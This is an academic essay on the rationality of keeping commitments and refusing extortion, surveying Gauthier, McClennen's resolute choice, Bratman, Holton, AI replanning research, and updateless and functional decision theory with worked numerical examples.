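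A failed threat is different, as Gauthier shows with two farms on the same lane. The farmer at the far end decides to stop helping to maintain the stretch they share, because his neighbour will have to maintain it anyway. The neighbour threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the threat fails and the neighbour carries it out, he loses the use of the lane. Had he never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone and kept using it, which he prefers. Carrying out the threat is therefore irrational, and if he knows this, he cannot sincerely make the threat.

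This committed Gauthier to withdrawing his 1984 defence of deterrence. On the earlier view, it was rational for an agent to carry out a failed threat if making it had been rational given what she knew. Gauthier came to think that this ignored what she had learned from the failure, which was that she had been wrong to believe that threatening was the best thing to do. The farmer whose neighbour has helped him has discovered no such mistake, because his assurance had the effect he wanted.

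The new rule can also rule out useful promises that carry a risk. Suppose that harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer, and that exchanging help is worth 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, or 6.4 on average. If he is unlucky, he would have been better off making no promise, so he will not keep it. His neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns his help, 0 if the farmer doesn't, and 9 if the neighbour never helps. Because the farmer will keep his promise only four times in five, helping is worth 8 on average to the neighbour, so he doesn't help.

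### What the 1994 rule means for a refuser

A target who commits himself to refusing one particular extorter is in the same position as the farmer whose threat failed. Once the demand arrives, his expected loss from refusing is 50, but he would have lost only 10 if he had never made the commitment. So he should pay, and because he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely commit himself to refusing.

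Gauthier avoids some of these results by considering policies as well as single commitments. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. In one instance, retaliating may cost more than it gains, even counting the effect on the firm's reputation. But if the policy as a whole has left the firm better off than it would have been without the policy, Gauthier thinks it should still retaliate.

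Suppose, then, that ten extorters will approach a target during his life, and that each has a 0.9 chance of recognising him as a refuser. If he has no policy, he pays ten times and loses 100. If he has a policy of refusing, he expects to lose 5 to each extorter, or 50 in all. If the first extorter fails to recognise him, he expects refusing to cost 40 more than paying, but he also expects the policy to save him 45 over the other nine encounters. He still expects to be better off than if he had never adopted the policy, so he should refuse.

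If nine extorters have already recognised him and left him alone, he has saved 90, and he should refuse the tenth as well. Reputation could not justify this last refusal. Gauthier's rule gives him a reason because it counts the benefits that the policy has already brought, which nothing he does now can take away. (He may never know how many extorters looked at him and moved on, so he has to estimate them.)

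The rule also has limits. If the target will face fewer than nine extorters, he cannot expect to recover the cost of refusing the first one. The policy is still worth having beforehand, but he can foresee abandoning it if he is unlucky at the start. Even with ten extorters, if the first two both fail to recognise him, refusing both costs him 80 more than paying, and he expects to gain only 40 from the other eight. He should then pay the second, so an extorter who knows that a refuser has recently suffered for refusing has more reason to threaten him.

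Very large threats are also a problem. Gauthier says that a rational agent cannot sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would lose her more if carried out than her policy could ever gain. The same must hold for refusals. Suppose the extorter in the ransom case threatens a harm of 1,000 instead of 100, and extorters now recognise refusers 99% of the time. Refusing one threat loses the target 490 more than paying, and if he meets ten extorters in his life, being a refuser could never save him that much. He therefore has to pay, although before any threat is made, being a refuser would halve his expected loss. This gives extorters a reason to threaten as much harm as people will believe.

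Parfit's objection to (B) still applies where the rule does support refusing. The threat-ignorer's disposition once saved his life, so even if he dies today, he is better off than he would have been without that disposition. By Gauthier's rule, he should therefore keep the coconut. The target who refuses his last extorter likewise gives up 40 because of benefits he has already received. His refusal looks much more sensible, but that may only be because he has less to lose.

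Gauthier admitted that the theory was incomplete. He concluded that no account of rational choice can guarantee its followers the best expected result at every point in time, because expectations change as events unfold.

### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh agreed with Gauthier's 1984 conclusion that it can be rational both to intend to retaliate and to do it, but not with his reasons. He thought that Gauthier and his critics wrongly assumed that an agent's preferences stay the same throughout. He proposed that a nation that wants to minimise harm can best do so by changing what it wants. It should come to prefer minimal harm unless someone attacks it, and retaliation above everything else if someone does. Its enemies will see this and probably leave it alone. If they attack anyway, it will retaliate because that is now what it most wants.

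Changing one's preferences is consistent with the rule that a rational agent always does what best satisfies its current preferences. In the ransom case, the target would have to come to dislike giving in to extorters enough to outweigh the extra expected loss of 40 from refusing. He would then refuse as a straightforward maximizer, without needing to honour an earlier plan or consult the policy behind it.

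Lewis wrote that muttering "I shall" in the right tone of voice does not create an intention, so to give oneself the intention to retaliate, one would have to give oneself a desire to retaliate. But if this desire did not fit with one's other desires, retaliating would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy one desire at the expense of the others. MacIntosh replies that the agent should revise all its desires so that none conflicts with retaliating. After an attack, the nation has no reason to return to its old preferences, because it no longer has the preference that would have given it a reason.

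MacIntosh thinks people can satisfy a preference by giving it up. He imagines being offered something he badly wants, on condition that he comes to want badly not to have it. If he changes his preference, he gets the thing but won't enjoy it. He thinks the change can still be rational, because people often want things to happen whether or not they will be there to enjoy them. For example, someone who makes a will wants her family to have her money after she is dead.

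MacIntosh's proposal depends on the difference between what people prefer and what is in their interests, which Parfit deliberately ignored. A threat-ignorer who had come to prefer death to giving in would be doing what he most wanted when he kept the coconut. But keeping it would still be bad for him, so someone who accepts the Self-interest Theory would still call the act irrational. MacIntosh has since compared theories of rationality by Gauthier's own test, how well people who follow a theory achieve their aims. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, he argues that his theory does better than both of Gauthier's.

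MacIntosh's proposal explains how a clear-headed agent could refuse without regarding his refusal as a mistake, but not how he could change his preferences. Kavka's lazy student had to enrol at a good college to change his. Changing one's preferences is also risky. If extorters later became so bad at recognising refusers that q fell to 0.2, the target would be much better off, by his original standards, as someone who pays. But he would no longer have those standards, and his new ones would give him no reason to change back.

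## Resolute choice and not reopening a decision

MacIntosh's target has to acquire new preferences before the threat arrives. McClennen thought that an agent could carry out a plan to her own disadvantage without any such change, because it had been right to adopt the plan. He called this resolute choice and compared it with two other ways of choosing over time. A naive chooser (McClennen's word was "myopic") takes the next step of whatever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether she will follow the rest. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and plans around it. In *Connections* (1990), a chapter of the book that developed his theory, McClennen traces the distinction to an article by the economist Robert Strotz.

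### Three choosers and a gym

Skalse and Abate (2025) use a decision tree to distinguish the three choosers in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. A woman can go home or buy a gym membership. If she buys it, she can then go home or exercise, and if she exercises, she later enjoys the benefits. Buying the membership is worth −1 to her, exercising −16, the benefits 30, and going home 0.

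She cares less about things the further off they are, as people often do. She gives full weight to what happens now, half weight to the next step and a third to the one after. At the start, joining and exercising is therefore worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Going home is worth 0, and joining but then going home is worth −1, so the best plan is to join and exercise. Once she has joined, every outcome is one step closer, and exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Going home is still worth 0, so she now prefers that.

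| Chooser | What she does | Value, judged at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Joins, meaning to exercise, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees this and goes home at once | 0 |
| Resolute | Joins and exercises | 1 |

The resolute chooser ends up with the most, and she does so without a binding device. The sophisticated chooser could do as well if she had one, such as a friend who would collect 2 from her for skipping the gym. She would then exercise once she had joined, so joining would be worthwhile.

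In the ransom case, a naive target sincerely plans to refuse but pays when the demand comes. A sophisticated target expects to pay, so he looks for a law or contract that would stop him. A resolute target refuses because that was his plan.

Skalse and Abate want to infer what people value from how they behave, so they need exact definitions of each way of choosing. Let d(t) be the weight that an agent gives to a reward t steps away, and let ξ be the history so far, which is |ξ| steps long. The value of following policy π after that history, with weights that start from d(n), is

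V^(π,n)(ξ) = E[ d(n)·R₀ + d(n+1)·R₁ + d(n+2)·R₂ + … ]

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards still to come and E is the average over chance events. Then:

- π is resolute if, after every history ξ, no other policy has a higher value with n = |ξ|. The agent goes on using the weights it had at the start.
- π is naive if every action it might take after ξ is the next step of some policy with the highest value at n = 0. The weights start afresh, and the agent assumes that it will follow through.
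- π is sophisticated if every action it might take after ξ is the best one at n = 0, given that π itself will choose all the later actions.

After joining the gym, the resolute chooser still values exercising at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so she exercises. Skalse and Abate prove that the three definitions pick out the same policies if the agent discounts exponentially, so that each extra step of delay shrinks a reward's weight by the same factor. Any other kind of discounting can make preferences reverse as time passes. They also show that a resolute agent, unlike a naive or sophisticated one, may have to keep track of time, because the right action in a given situation can depend on when the agent reached it.

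These definitions fit the gym case much better than extortion. In this framework, what happens next depends only on the current situation and the agent's action, so nobody can respond to the agent's policy. The target in the ransom case also has no preferences that shift over time. An agent that is resolute in Skalse and Abate's sense would therefore pay, like the other two, because the definition requires it to keep its original weights on future rewards, not to keep its word.

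### Why McClennen thought it rational rather than wilful

McClennen needed to distinguish resolute choice from sticking to a plan out of stubbornness. According to *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), he thought resolution has advantages when its result is at least as good as the sophisticated chooser's, judged by the agent's preferences at every point.

The paper's example is a coffee break. Before it starts, the writer prefers watching one episode of a television series to watching none, and none to two, because after two the work won't get done. After one episode, the writer prefers two to one, but still prefers one to none. Later the original preferences return. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would watch a second episode, so she watches none. A resolute chooser watches one and stops, and at every moment, even when tempted, she prefers this to having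 watched none.

The gym example fails this test. Just after joining, the woman values exercising at −1, whereas if she had been sophisticated and gone home she would have been at 0. She does best only by the standard she had at the start, so her later self could complain. McClennen's case for resolution therefore covers fewer cases than the formal definition does. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, confirms that for McClennen an outcome is best only if the earlier and later selves can agree on it.

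Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, says the selves might agree because both see that abandoning the plan would leave them worse off, or because both want to avoid the harm of a conflict between them. She objects that McClennen's idea can justify sticking to a plan even where neither reason applies, so it does not rest on usefulness. She adds that this implies, as McClennen accepts, that an agent who never made a plan can still consider what she would have resolved to do if she had thought about it. The traveller stopped by a robber in a strange city might reason this way, since she had probably made no plan for robbers.

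McClennen also denied that a resolute agent acts against her preferences. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), he says that she always does what she then most prefers, but that she does not rank each act solely by the outcome it would lead to if nothing had come before. Her preferences among acts depend on their context, and he thought that such preferences can be useful and therefore rational, although he knew that most theorists disagreed. On this view, she does not have to force herself to carry out the plan. This brings him close to MacIntosh, but it leaves open how making a plan produces the preference for carrying it out, a question that MacIntosh's proposal did not raise.

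### The toxin and the unlucky refuser

McClennen agreed with Gauthier that someone who did well to adopt a plan to drink Kavka's toxin is rationally required to drink it. His test supports this view, because both at midnight and the next afternoon the resolute chooser prefers her outcome, a million dollars and a day of illness, to the sophisticated chooser's, which is nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this conclusion absurd and take it as a reason to reject the theory behind it.

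Refusing an extorter is harder to defend. Even if extorters recognise nine refusers in ten, the one they miss expects to lose 50 by keeping to his plan, while a sophisticated target would have lost only 10. He is worse off for being resolute, so McClennen's test does not support refusing, just as Gauthier's 1994 rule did not support a single refusal.

McClennen answered the charge of stubbornness by arguing that the later self has reason to go along with the plan. The unlucky refuser's later self has no such reason, so a defender of resolution who judges the plan only by what it promised at the start cannot use McClennen's answer in this case.

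### Does only the future count?

Verbeek sets out three conditions that McClennen thought plausible for planning over time:

- Dynamic consistency: if a plan is acceptable at the start, its remaining steps stay acceptable as the agent carries it out, unless she learns something new.
- Normal and extensive form coincidence: the agent should aim for the same outcome whether she reaches it by one choice or by several.
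- Separability: at each point, the rest of a plan is acceptable only if it would be acceptable as a brand new plan from there.

An agent whose preferences stay stable in the way standard theory requires can satisfy all three conditions, but the woman at the gym cannot. If she is naive, she abandons a plan she had accepted, so she is dynamically inconsistent. If she is sophisticated, she goes home, although she would have chosen to join and exercise if a single choice at the door had settled everything. A resolute chooser avoids both faults but gives up separability, because she would not choose to exercise if she had found herself inside the gym with a membership and no earlier plan.

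The main objection to resolute choice is that separability seems to be part of what it means to choose for the sake of results. Suppose that an extorter threatens two shopkeepers who have identical shops, identical savings and no later extorters to face. One planned years ago to refuse, and the other never thought about it. Each can lose 10 by paying or risk 100 by refusing. If the planner ought to refuse and the other ought to pay, the difference is due only to the past, which neither can change. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* describes this as the worry that "the dead hand of the past" moves the resolute agent.

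McClennen replies that separability prevents the sophisticated chooser from carrying out the best plan. She treats going home from the gym as a fact about the future and plans around it. But going home is her own choice, and she expects to make it only because she expects to consider her options afresh when she gets there. If she stopped reconsidering, she could carry out the better plan. This seems right about what she loses by accepting separability. Whether that loss shows that separability is mistaken depends on whether a way of choosing is rational because it gets good results.

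### Whether success vindicates a way of choosing

Verbeek uses McClennen's term "pragmatic foundationalism" for the view that success by the agent's own standards is both necessary and sufficient for a method of choice to be rational. Verbeek argues that it is neither.

Luck is the simplest reason for doubt. Someone who doesn't mind risk chooses well if she gives up a certain $1 for a one-in-ten chance of $100, even if she then wins nothing. Expected utility theory accounts for this by using expected success, not actual success, as the standard. Verbeek therefore sets chance aside and looks only at choices over time. Chance can't be set aside for the refuser, however. His expectations change when the threat arrives, so the advice to use the method with the best expected results doesn't settle what he should do.

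The philosopher David Velleman made the deeper objection that anyone who picks a method of choice by its results is already using a method of choice, and whether that method is correct is the point in dispute. He thought that finding the right method means discovering what is true, as in forming a belief. Verbeek shares this intuition but does not think it refutes the pragmatist, who sees accepting a theory of rationality as a decision about what to adopt.

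Gauthier's 1994 theory rejects this comparison with belief. Verbeek illustrates why with the example of a Russian under Stalin, who would have been safer believing everything the Communist Party claimed, and could have known this while also knowing that the evidence was against those claims. Gauthier saw no equivalent for actions, because someone who knew that a particular lottery ticket would win could not think it irrational to buy it. Verbeek answers that Gauthier compared the wrong things, because beliefs aim at truth just as actions aim at success. Someone who knew that ignoring the usual evidence would give her a true belief would already have good evidence for that belief. So a sound method of acting, like a sound method of forming beliefs, can fail in a particular case, and an unsound one can succeed.

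This objection is convincing about single cases but weaker against a method that does better over many cases, since people would also prefer a way of forming beliefs that regularly got more of them right.

Verbeek's more concrete argument is that a change of preference can call for any of the three ways of choosing. In one example, someone would most like to take an addictive drug once and then stop, but expects to want more after taking it. He would probably lack the willpower to stop and would later deplore the addiction, so he should be sophisticated and not start. In another, a boy of about ten finds girls disgusting but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. A sophisticated boy would enrol in an all-male military boarding school to avoid the change, and a resolute one would keep away from girls whatever he came to feel. Verbeek thinks the boy should do neither and should let his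 preferences develop.

His example in favour of resolution is a woman who wants to minimise her greatest possible regret. She has three lotteries to choose from and no idea which of three events will occur. Her regret in each event is the difference between what she wins and the most she could have won.

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret, with all three available | Greatest regret, with only A and C available |
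|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | not available |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

An agent can take option B now, or turn it down and choose between A and C later. She plans to choose A, but once B is gone, C would leave her with less regret. Verbeek thinks she should still choose A, because regret concerns everything she could have had, including B.

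These examples show that knowing how someone ranks the outcomes at each moment isn't enough to tell which one is best for her. The ransom case avoids this problem because the target's aim never changes. So Verbeek's doubts about whose preferences to trust don't count against a resolute refuser, although the disagreement about which expectation to use remains.

### Bratman on plans and regret

Resolute choice requires an agent to consider a better option and reject it. A more modest proposal is that she should often not reconsider her decision at all. Bratman's theory of planning gives some reasons for this. People have limited time and attention, and they use plans to coordinate their actions with each other and with their own future actions. A plan reconsidered every hour would be useless for coordination. He therefore holds that there is general rational pressure to keep to a plan unless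 something is wrong with it.

The benefit of sticking to a decision is clearest when the reasons don't settle what to do. The philosopher John Broome considers Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and saving Isaac are values that Abraham cannot weigh against each other, he may reasonably set out, and he may also reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. He would avoid that outcome by sticking to either plan.

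Bratman also proposed a no-regret condition, under which a planner should consider how she will see things at the end of the plan and should normally not change it in ways she will then regret. He applied this to Warren Quinn's puzzle about a man attached to an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week the man can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each move seems worth making, but at the top he would be in agony. A rational planner chooses a setting to stop at and does not revise it, because a series of small revisions would take him to a setting he would regret.

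Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that he needs a plan. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web won't miss the deadline because of one more second. She only has to stop in good time, not necessarily at a moment she fixed beforehand. This works for projects with many small parts, none of which matters much. It is less useful to someone who refuses to pay extorters, because they can learn from a single payment that he will give in.

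The no-regret condition gives little support to refusing an extorter. A target who pays 10 to a stranger and never hears from him again has taken a small loss to avoid an even chance of losing 100. He may wish that the extorter had left him alone, but he won't regret having paid. A target who keeps to his plan and suffers the harm may well regret that. The toxin case is similar, since someone who kept the million dollars and poured the toxin away would have nothing to regret. So the condition explains why people should resist temptation without implying that they should drink the toxin or refuse to pay the extorter.

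In later work, Bratman moved away from the idea that a rational planner acts against her current preferences. He suggests that when she ought to keep to a plan that conflicts with her preferences, she may be under rational pressure to change those preferences.

### Holton on resolutions

The philosopher Richard Holton applied a similar idea to willpower. *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (Cohen and Handfield, 2010) describes and revises his account. Holton defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms to overcome contrary inclinations she expects to have later. On his account, strength of will mainly consists in not reopening the question. The resolution does not have to add a reason for the act, so his account does not imply that people could justify anything by deciding to do it.

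Not every change of mind is weak. Someone who intends to drink some water but stops being thirsty on the way to the tap has no reason to go on. Holton proposed five provisional rules for when it is rational to tend to reconsider an intention and when it is rational to tend not to. These rules conflict for a target who has resolved to refuse extorters and now faces one.

| Circumstance | Rational tendency | Does it apply to the threatened target? |
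|---|---|---|
| She faces the very temptation that the resolution was meant to overcome | Not to reconsider | Yes, since he made the resolution for this situation |
| Her judgment will be worse than when she made the resolution | Not to reconsider | Often, if he is frightened or short of time |
| The reasons for the resolution no longer hold | To reconsider | Yes, if its only purpose was to prevent the threat |
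| Circumstances are importantly different from what she expected | To reconsider | No, if he knew that some extorters would misjudge him |
| She made an important mistake in her original reasoning | To reconsider | Only if, for example, he overestimated how well extorters can read him |

Holton knew the rules could conflict, and thought people have to learn from experience which to rely on. Cohen and Handfield object that this makes it too easy to be rational. A patient about to have a painful operation is probably in a worse state to judge than she was at home, and a tendency not to reconsider in that state is useful. But she has also discovered that she fears pain more than she realised, and a tendency to reconsider after such a discovery is useful too. Whichever she does, she is acting on a useful tendency. If Holton made the rules precise enough to always give the right answer, they would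 amount to the advice to do whatever benefits you, which is the view he was trying to avoid.

Cohen and Handfield replace the rules with an account of resolve as a capacity to stop deliberating. A diner who has ordered salmon uses it to avoid calling the waiter back when other dishes go past. An undecided person can also use it to settle on something. Cohen and Handfield think people need this capacity to be agents at all, whether or not it benefits them on a given occasion. They illustrate this with the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who thinks so much about every reason that he can neither begin nor finish anything. They admit they cannot prove this view and offer it as a plausible sketch.

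Cohen and Handfield also judge the proper use of resolve by what benefits typical people. Resolve is valuable where a person's judgment has shifted only because a reward is nearer, or where the reasons never favoured one option. Where the reasons have really changed, they think reason should prevail over resolve. Someone who stubbornly ignores such changes might be lucky enough to gain by it, but they say he would still be misusing resolve. This seems to describe a refuser whom extorters recognise nine times in ten. He benefits from never reconsidering, but when the threat arrives he has a real new reason to pay. He could answer that the reason isn't new to him, because he foresaw it when he made the resolution.

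Not reconsidering helps with Kavka's problem about forming the intention. A target who knows that he won't recalculate can expect to refuse, so he can intend to, even if he doesn't believe that recalculating would favor refusing. But the extorter has every reason to make him recalculate, by telling him the price, the likely damage and how little anyone else will ever know.

### Is a threat like a temptation?

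Willpower is easiest to defend when a person's preferences shift for a while and then return. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* argues that resolute choice is surprisingly hard to justify even then. Gauthier's 1994 rule compares keeping a resolution with never having made one. A farmer deciding whether to return his neighbour's help can easily apply it, because he wants the same things throughout. But a television viewer who has finished one episode now prefers to watch another, and judged by that preference, the best way of deliberating is one that lets her watch it.

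Gauthier suggested that she act on preferences that don't depend on the moment. Even while tempted, she would like to watch only one episode tomorrow. The paper replies that she would like it even better to stop at one on every day except today. McClennen suggested that her earlier and later selves cooperate. But if the two selves are like separate people, the later one never agreed to anything. If they are the same person, she has changed her mind and doesn't have to carry on, just as nobody has to keep helping a neighbour who no longer wants help.

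An easier defence is that the tempted viewer may still really want to get her work done, and her preference for a second episode may not reflect what she cares about. Stopping would then be rational for the ordinary reason that it gets her what she wants. The paper concludes that, in cases of temptation, special arguments for resolution are usually either unsuccessful or unnecessary.

Extortion is more like the farmer and toxin cases than the television case. The target's aim stays the same, so the objection about shifting standards does not apply to him. But he also cannot use the easier defence, because he still knows what he cares about when he sees that paying is cheaper.

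Fear often distorts judgment when people face real threats. Suppose an extorter demands 10, threatens a loss of 100, and carries out only one threat in twenty. Refusing then costs 5 on average, so a calm target refuses. A frightened target may think the odds are even and pay. He avoids this mistake if he resolved in advance not to pay and does not reopen the question. A straightforward maximizer would approve of this resolution. It is much harder to justify a resolution that requires him to ignore a correct calculation.

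### How often an agent should reconsider

Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied reconsideration as a practical problem, since an agent that keeps checking its plan has less time to carry it out. In experiments from 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff found that agents that never reconsidered did better than more cautious ones when their world changed slowly, and worse when it changed fast. That makes sense, because checking is rarely useful in a slow world, while plans soon go out of date in a fast one. These are old results about simple agents.

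Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, describes a benchmark by Yuan and colleagues in which AI agents planned trips and then lost something they had counted on, such as a flight. No fixed strategy was best in every case. Methods that repaired the old itinerary kept 86–92% of it, while planning again from scratch kept 57–65%. Planning from scratch did better only when several things went wrong at once and the agent used the strongest planning model.

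Tewari, who works for the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, offers a theory of when each response is best in this paper, dated November 2026. Let d be the share of the plan that the damage affects. Repairing the plan is better than replacing it when

[c_P − c_R(d)] − Δ(d) + σ·n·[δ_P − δ_R(d)] > 0

Here c_P is the cost of making a new plan, c_R(d) is the cost of repairing the old one, and Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is. A new plan would change a share δ_P of the old plan's n actions, and a repair would change a share δ_R(d). The stability price, σ, is what each changed action costs because other people or agents were relying on it.

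Repair takes more work as the damage spreads, so the agent should normally repair the plan when the damage is below some threshold, replace the plan when it is above, and give up if even a new plan isn't worthwhile. With the paper's illustrative figures, the threshold is about 32% of the plan when changes inconvenience nobody, and it rises to about 65% when σ is 0.25. The amount of repair also depends on how the plan is structured. In a chain of twelve steps, where each depends on the one before, a random failure means rechecking 6.5 steps on average, counting the failed one. If the same twelve steps form four separate chains of three, the average is 2.

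The model also explains why an agent may sensibly keep to a plan that it would not choose afresh, since changing plans has a cost. Assessing the damage is worthwhile only if the result might change the decision. Tewari checked these results on thousands of randomly generated cases and found no exceptions. Such checks test whether the mathematics follows from the assumptions, not whether the assumptions fit real agents, and Tewari did not fit the model to experimental data.

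The result that matters most for commitment concerns agents that can make new plans with almost no effort, as AI systems increasingly can. If σ is also zero and a new plan is still worth having, such an agent should plan again at every disturbance, because only other people's reliance on the plan gives it a reason to keep to it. An agent built on this model would pay a one-off extorter, even though extorters decide whom to threaten by predicting what their targets will do. The model counts reliance as a loss to the agent when it changes its plan. By the time the threat arrives, the extorter has already relied on his prediction that the target will pay, and paying does not upset that reliance. With no later extorters watching, σ is zero for the target, so the model gives it no reason to refuse.

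## Updateless choice: picking a policy before the facts are known

Once a threat has arrived, the target cannot change the prediction that led to it, so an agent that looks for its best move from then on ignores that prediction. An agent using *updateless choice* takes the prediction into account. It asks which policy would have been best before it knew whether anyone would threaten it, then follows that policy. It does not need to have planned ahead, because it can do the whole calculation for the first time after receiving the threat.

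### Comparing whole policies

A target in the ransom case who chooses in this way reasons as follows.

1. He lists the possible worlds, meaning the ways things could have turned out, and keeps them all on the list whatever he has since observed. In one world the extorter can recognise a refuser, and in the other he can't.
2. He gives each world its *prior* probability, the one it had before he observed anything. If the recognition probability q is 0.9, these are 0.9 and 0.1.
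3. He lists the policies open to him, which here are paying if threatened and refusing if threatened.
4. He works out what happens in each world under each policy, including what other people do because they foresaw it.
5. He averages over the worlds and follows the policy with the best average, even if he later learns that he is in a world where it does badly.

| World | Prior probability | Loss if his policy is to pay | Loss if his policy is to refuse |
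|---|---|---|---|
| Extorter can recognise a refuser | 0.9 | 10 | 0, since no threat comes |
| Extorter cannot | 0.1 | 10 | 50 on average |
| Average over both worlds | | 10 | 5 |

So he refuses. In symbols,

best policy = argmax_π Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

Here P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent's policy is π. The sum runs over all the worlds, and argmax gives the policy that makes the sum largest.

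*Causal decision theory*, which many philosophers accept, evaluates single acts by what they will bring about:

best act = argmax_a Σ_w P(w | x) · U(w, a)

The straightforward maximizer of the earlier sections is a causal decision theorist. It first updates its probabilities on its observation x, then compares its possible acts while holding fixed everything they cannot causally affect. A threatened target who reasons this way pays, because he takes the threat as given.

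Unlike Parfit's threat-ignorer, an updateless target does not refuse every threat. If q were 0.5, a policy of refusing would lose him 25 on average, so he would pay.

He also does not ignore what he observes, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. Suppose that half of all extorters always carry out their threats and half never do, and that a target can tell which kind he faces once the threat arrives. Suppose also that q is 0.85, and that each extorter predicts how the target would treat extorters of the same kind. The target now has four policies to compare.

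| Policy | Loss to serious extorters | Loss to bluffers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse everyone | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Pay serious extorters, refuse bluffers | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Refuse serious extorters, pay bluffers | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |

The best policy is to pay only the serious extorters, as a causal decision theorist would. If q were 0.95, refusing a serious extorter would lose only 5 on average. The updateless target would then refuse everyone, while the causal decision theorist would still pay the serious extorters.

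### Dai's theory and functional decision theory

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 on the discussion forum LessWrong. His agent is a computer program, and so are the worlds it might be in. Some of those worlds contain the agent's program, or something that predicts it. When the agent receives an input, it works out how each world would run for each output it could give to that input, and it gives the output with the best total across all the worlds. The agent uses the input to identify which choice it is making, but does not drop any worlds from the total because of it.

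Dai later changed the theory so that the agent chooses its outputs for all inputs together. Suppose someone copies an agent and puts the copies in rooms 1 and 2, and each copy wins 10 if they press different buttons. Neither copy can work out the best button without knowing what the other will press. An agent that chooses a whole policy can settle on pressing A in room 1 and B in room 2.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops a closely related theory that treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which other people can also work out. Two good calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. In the same way, an accurate prediction of an agent's choice matches the choice without being caused by it.

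Their main illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both, since that gets her $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. She ends up with $11,000 on average, compared with $990,000 for someone who takes only the opaque box. A functional decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because she treats her choice as the output of a function, and if that output were to take both, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty.

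The two formulas in the paper show where the theories part:

- Causal: argmax_a E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- Functional: argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected utility given what follows the bar. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's operator *do* sets a variable to a value and changes only what depends on it. A causal decision theorist sets her physical act and takes her observation x as given. A functional decision theorist sets the output of her decision function for the input x. She does this given her beliefs P and a graph G of what depends on what, both logically and causally. Since she doesn't take x as given, she can consider that she would have seen something else if her function had a different output.

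With this formula, the agent chooses one act for one input, as in Dai's first version. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, but they say the difference doesn't matter in their examples. Another difference is that Dai's agent never revises the weights it gives to worlds, whereas the P in the functional formula could be an agent's beliefs after years of learning.

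Both theories differ from *evidential decision theory*, on which an agent should do whatever it would be happiest to learn that it had done. An evidential decision theorist, like a functional decision theorist, leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which she pays and a functional decision theorist does not. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be good news, because it would mean she has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites, and if she is known to pay, she will get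 the letter whenever her house is free of them.

### The hitchhiker and the lost coin toss

Parfit described a man dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if she thinks he will pay her once they arrive, when she can no longer make him pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the payment is $1,000, death would be as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. A causal decision theorist would have no reason to pay once he was in the city. If he knows this about himself, he can't honestly say he will pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave him in the desert.

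Suppose an updateless hitchhiker counts his death as a loss of $1 million. If his policy is to pay, he loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and dies in the other because the driver wrongly doubts him, for an expected loss of $10,990. If his policy is not to pay, he dies 99 times out of 100, for an expected loss of $990,000. So he pays, even though he is already safe. The driver needs to be right only slightly more than half the time for paying to be the better policy, whereas refusing a ransom is better only if the extorter recognises more than four refusers in five. The thresholds differ because being trusted saves the hitchhiker's life for $1,000, while a refuser saves only 10 when the extorter recognises him and gives up 40 when he doesn't.

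Vladimir Nesov posed a puzzle called counterfactual mugging in 2009. An honest and very accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks her for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of not paying was worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays, even though she now gets nothing in return.

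If an extorter fails to recognise that a target will refuse, the target is in the same position as the agent who lost the toss, because each ends up worse off by following a policy that was better in advance. Anyone who is sure that the agent should keep her $100 ought to doubt that the target should refuse.

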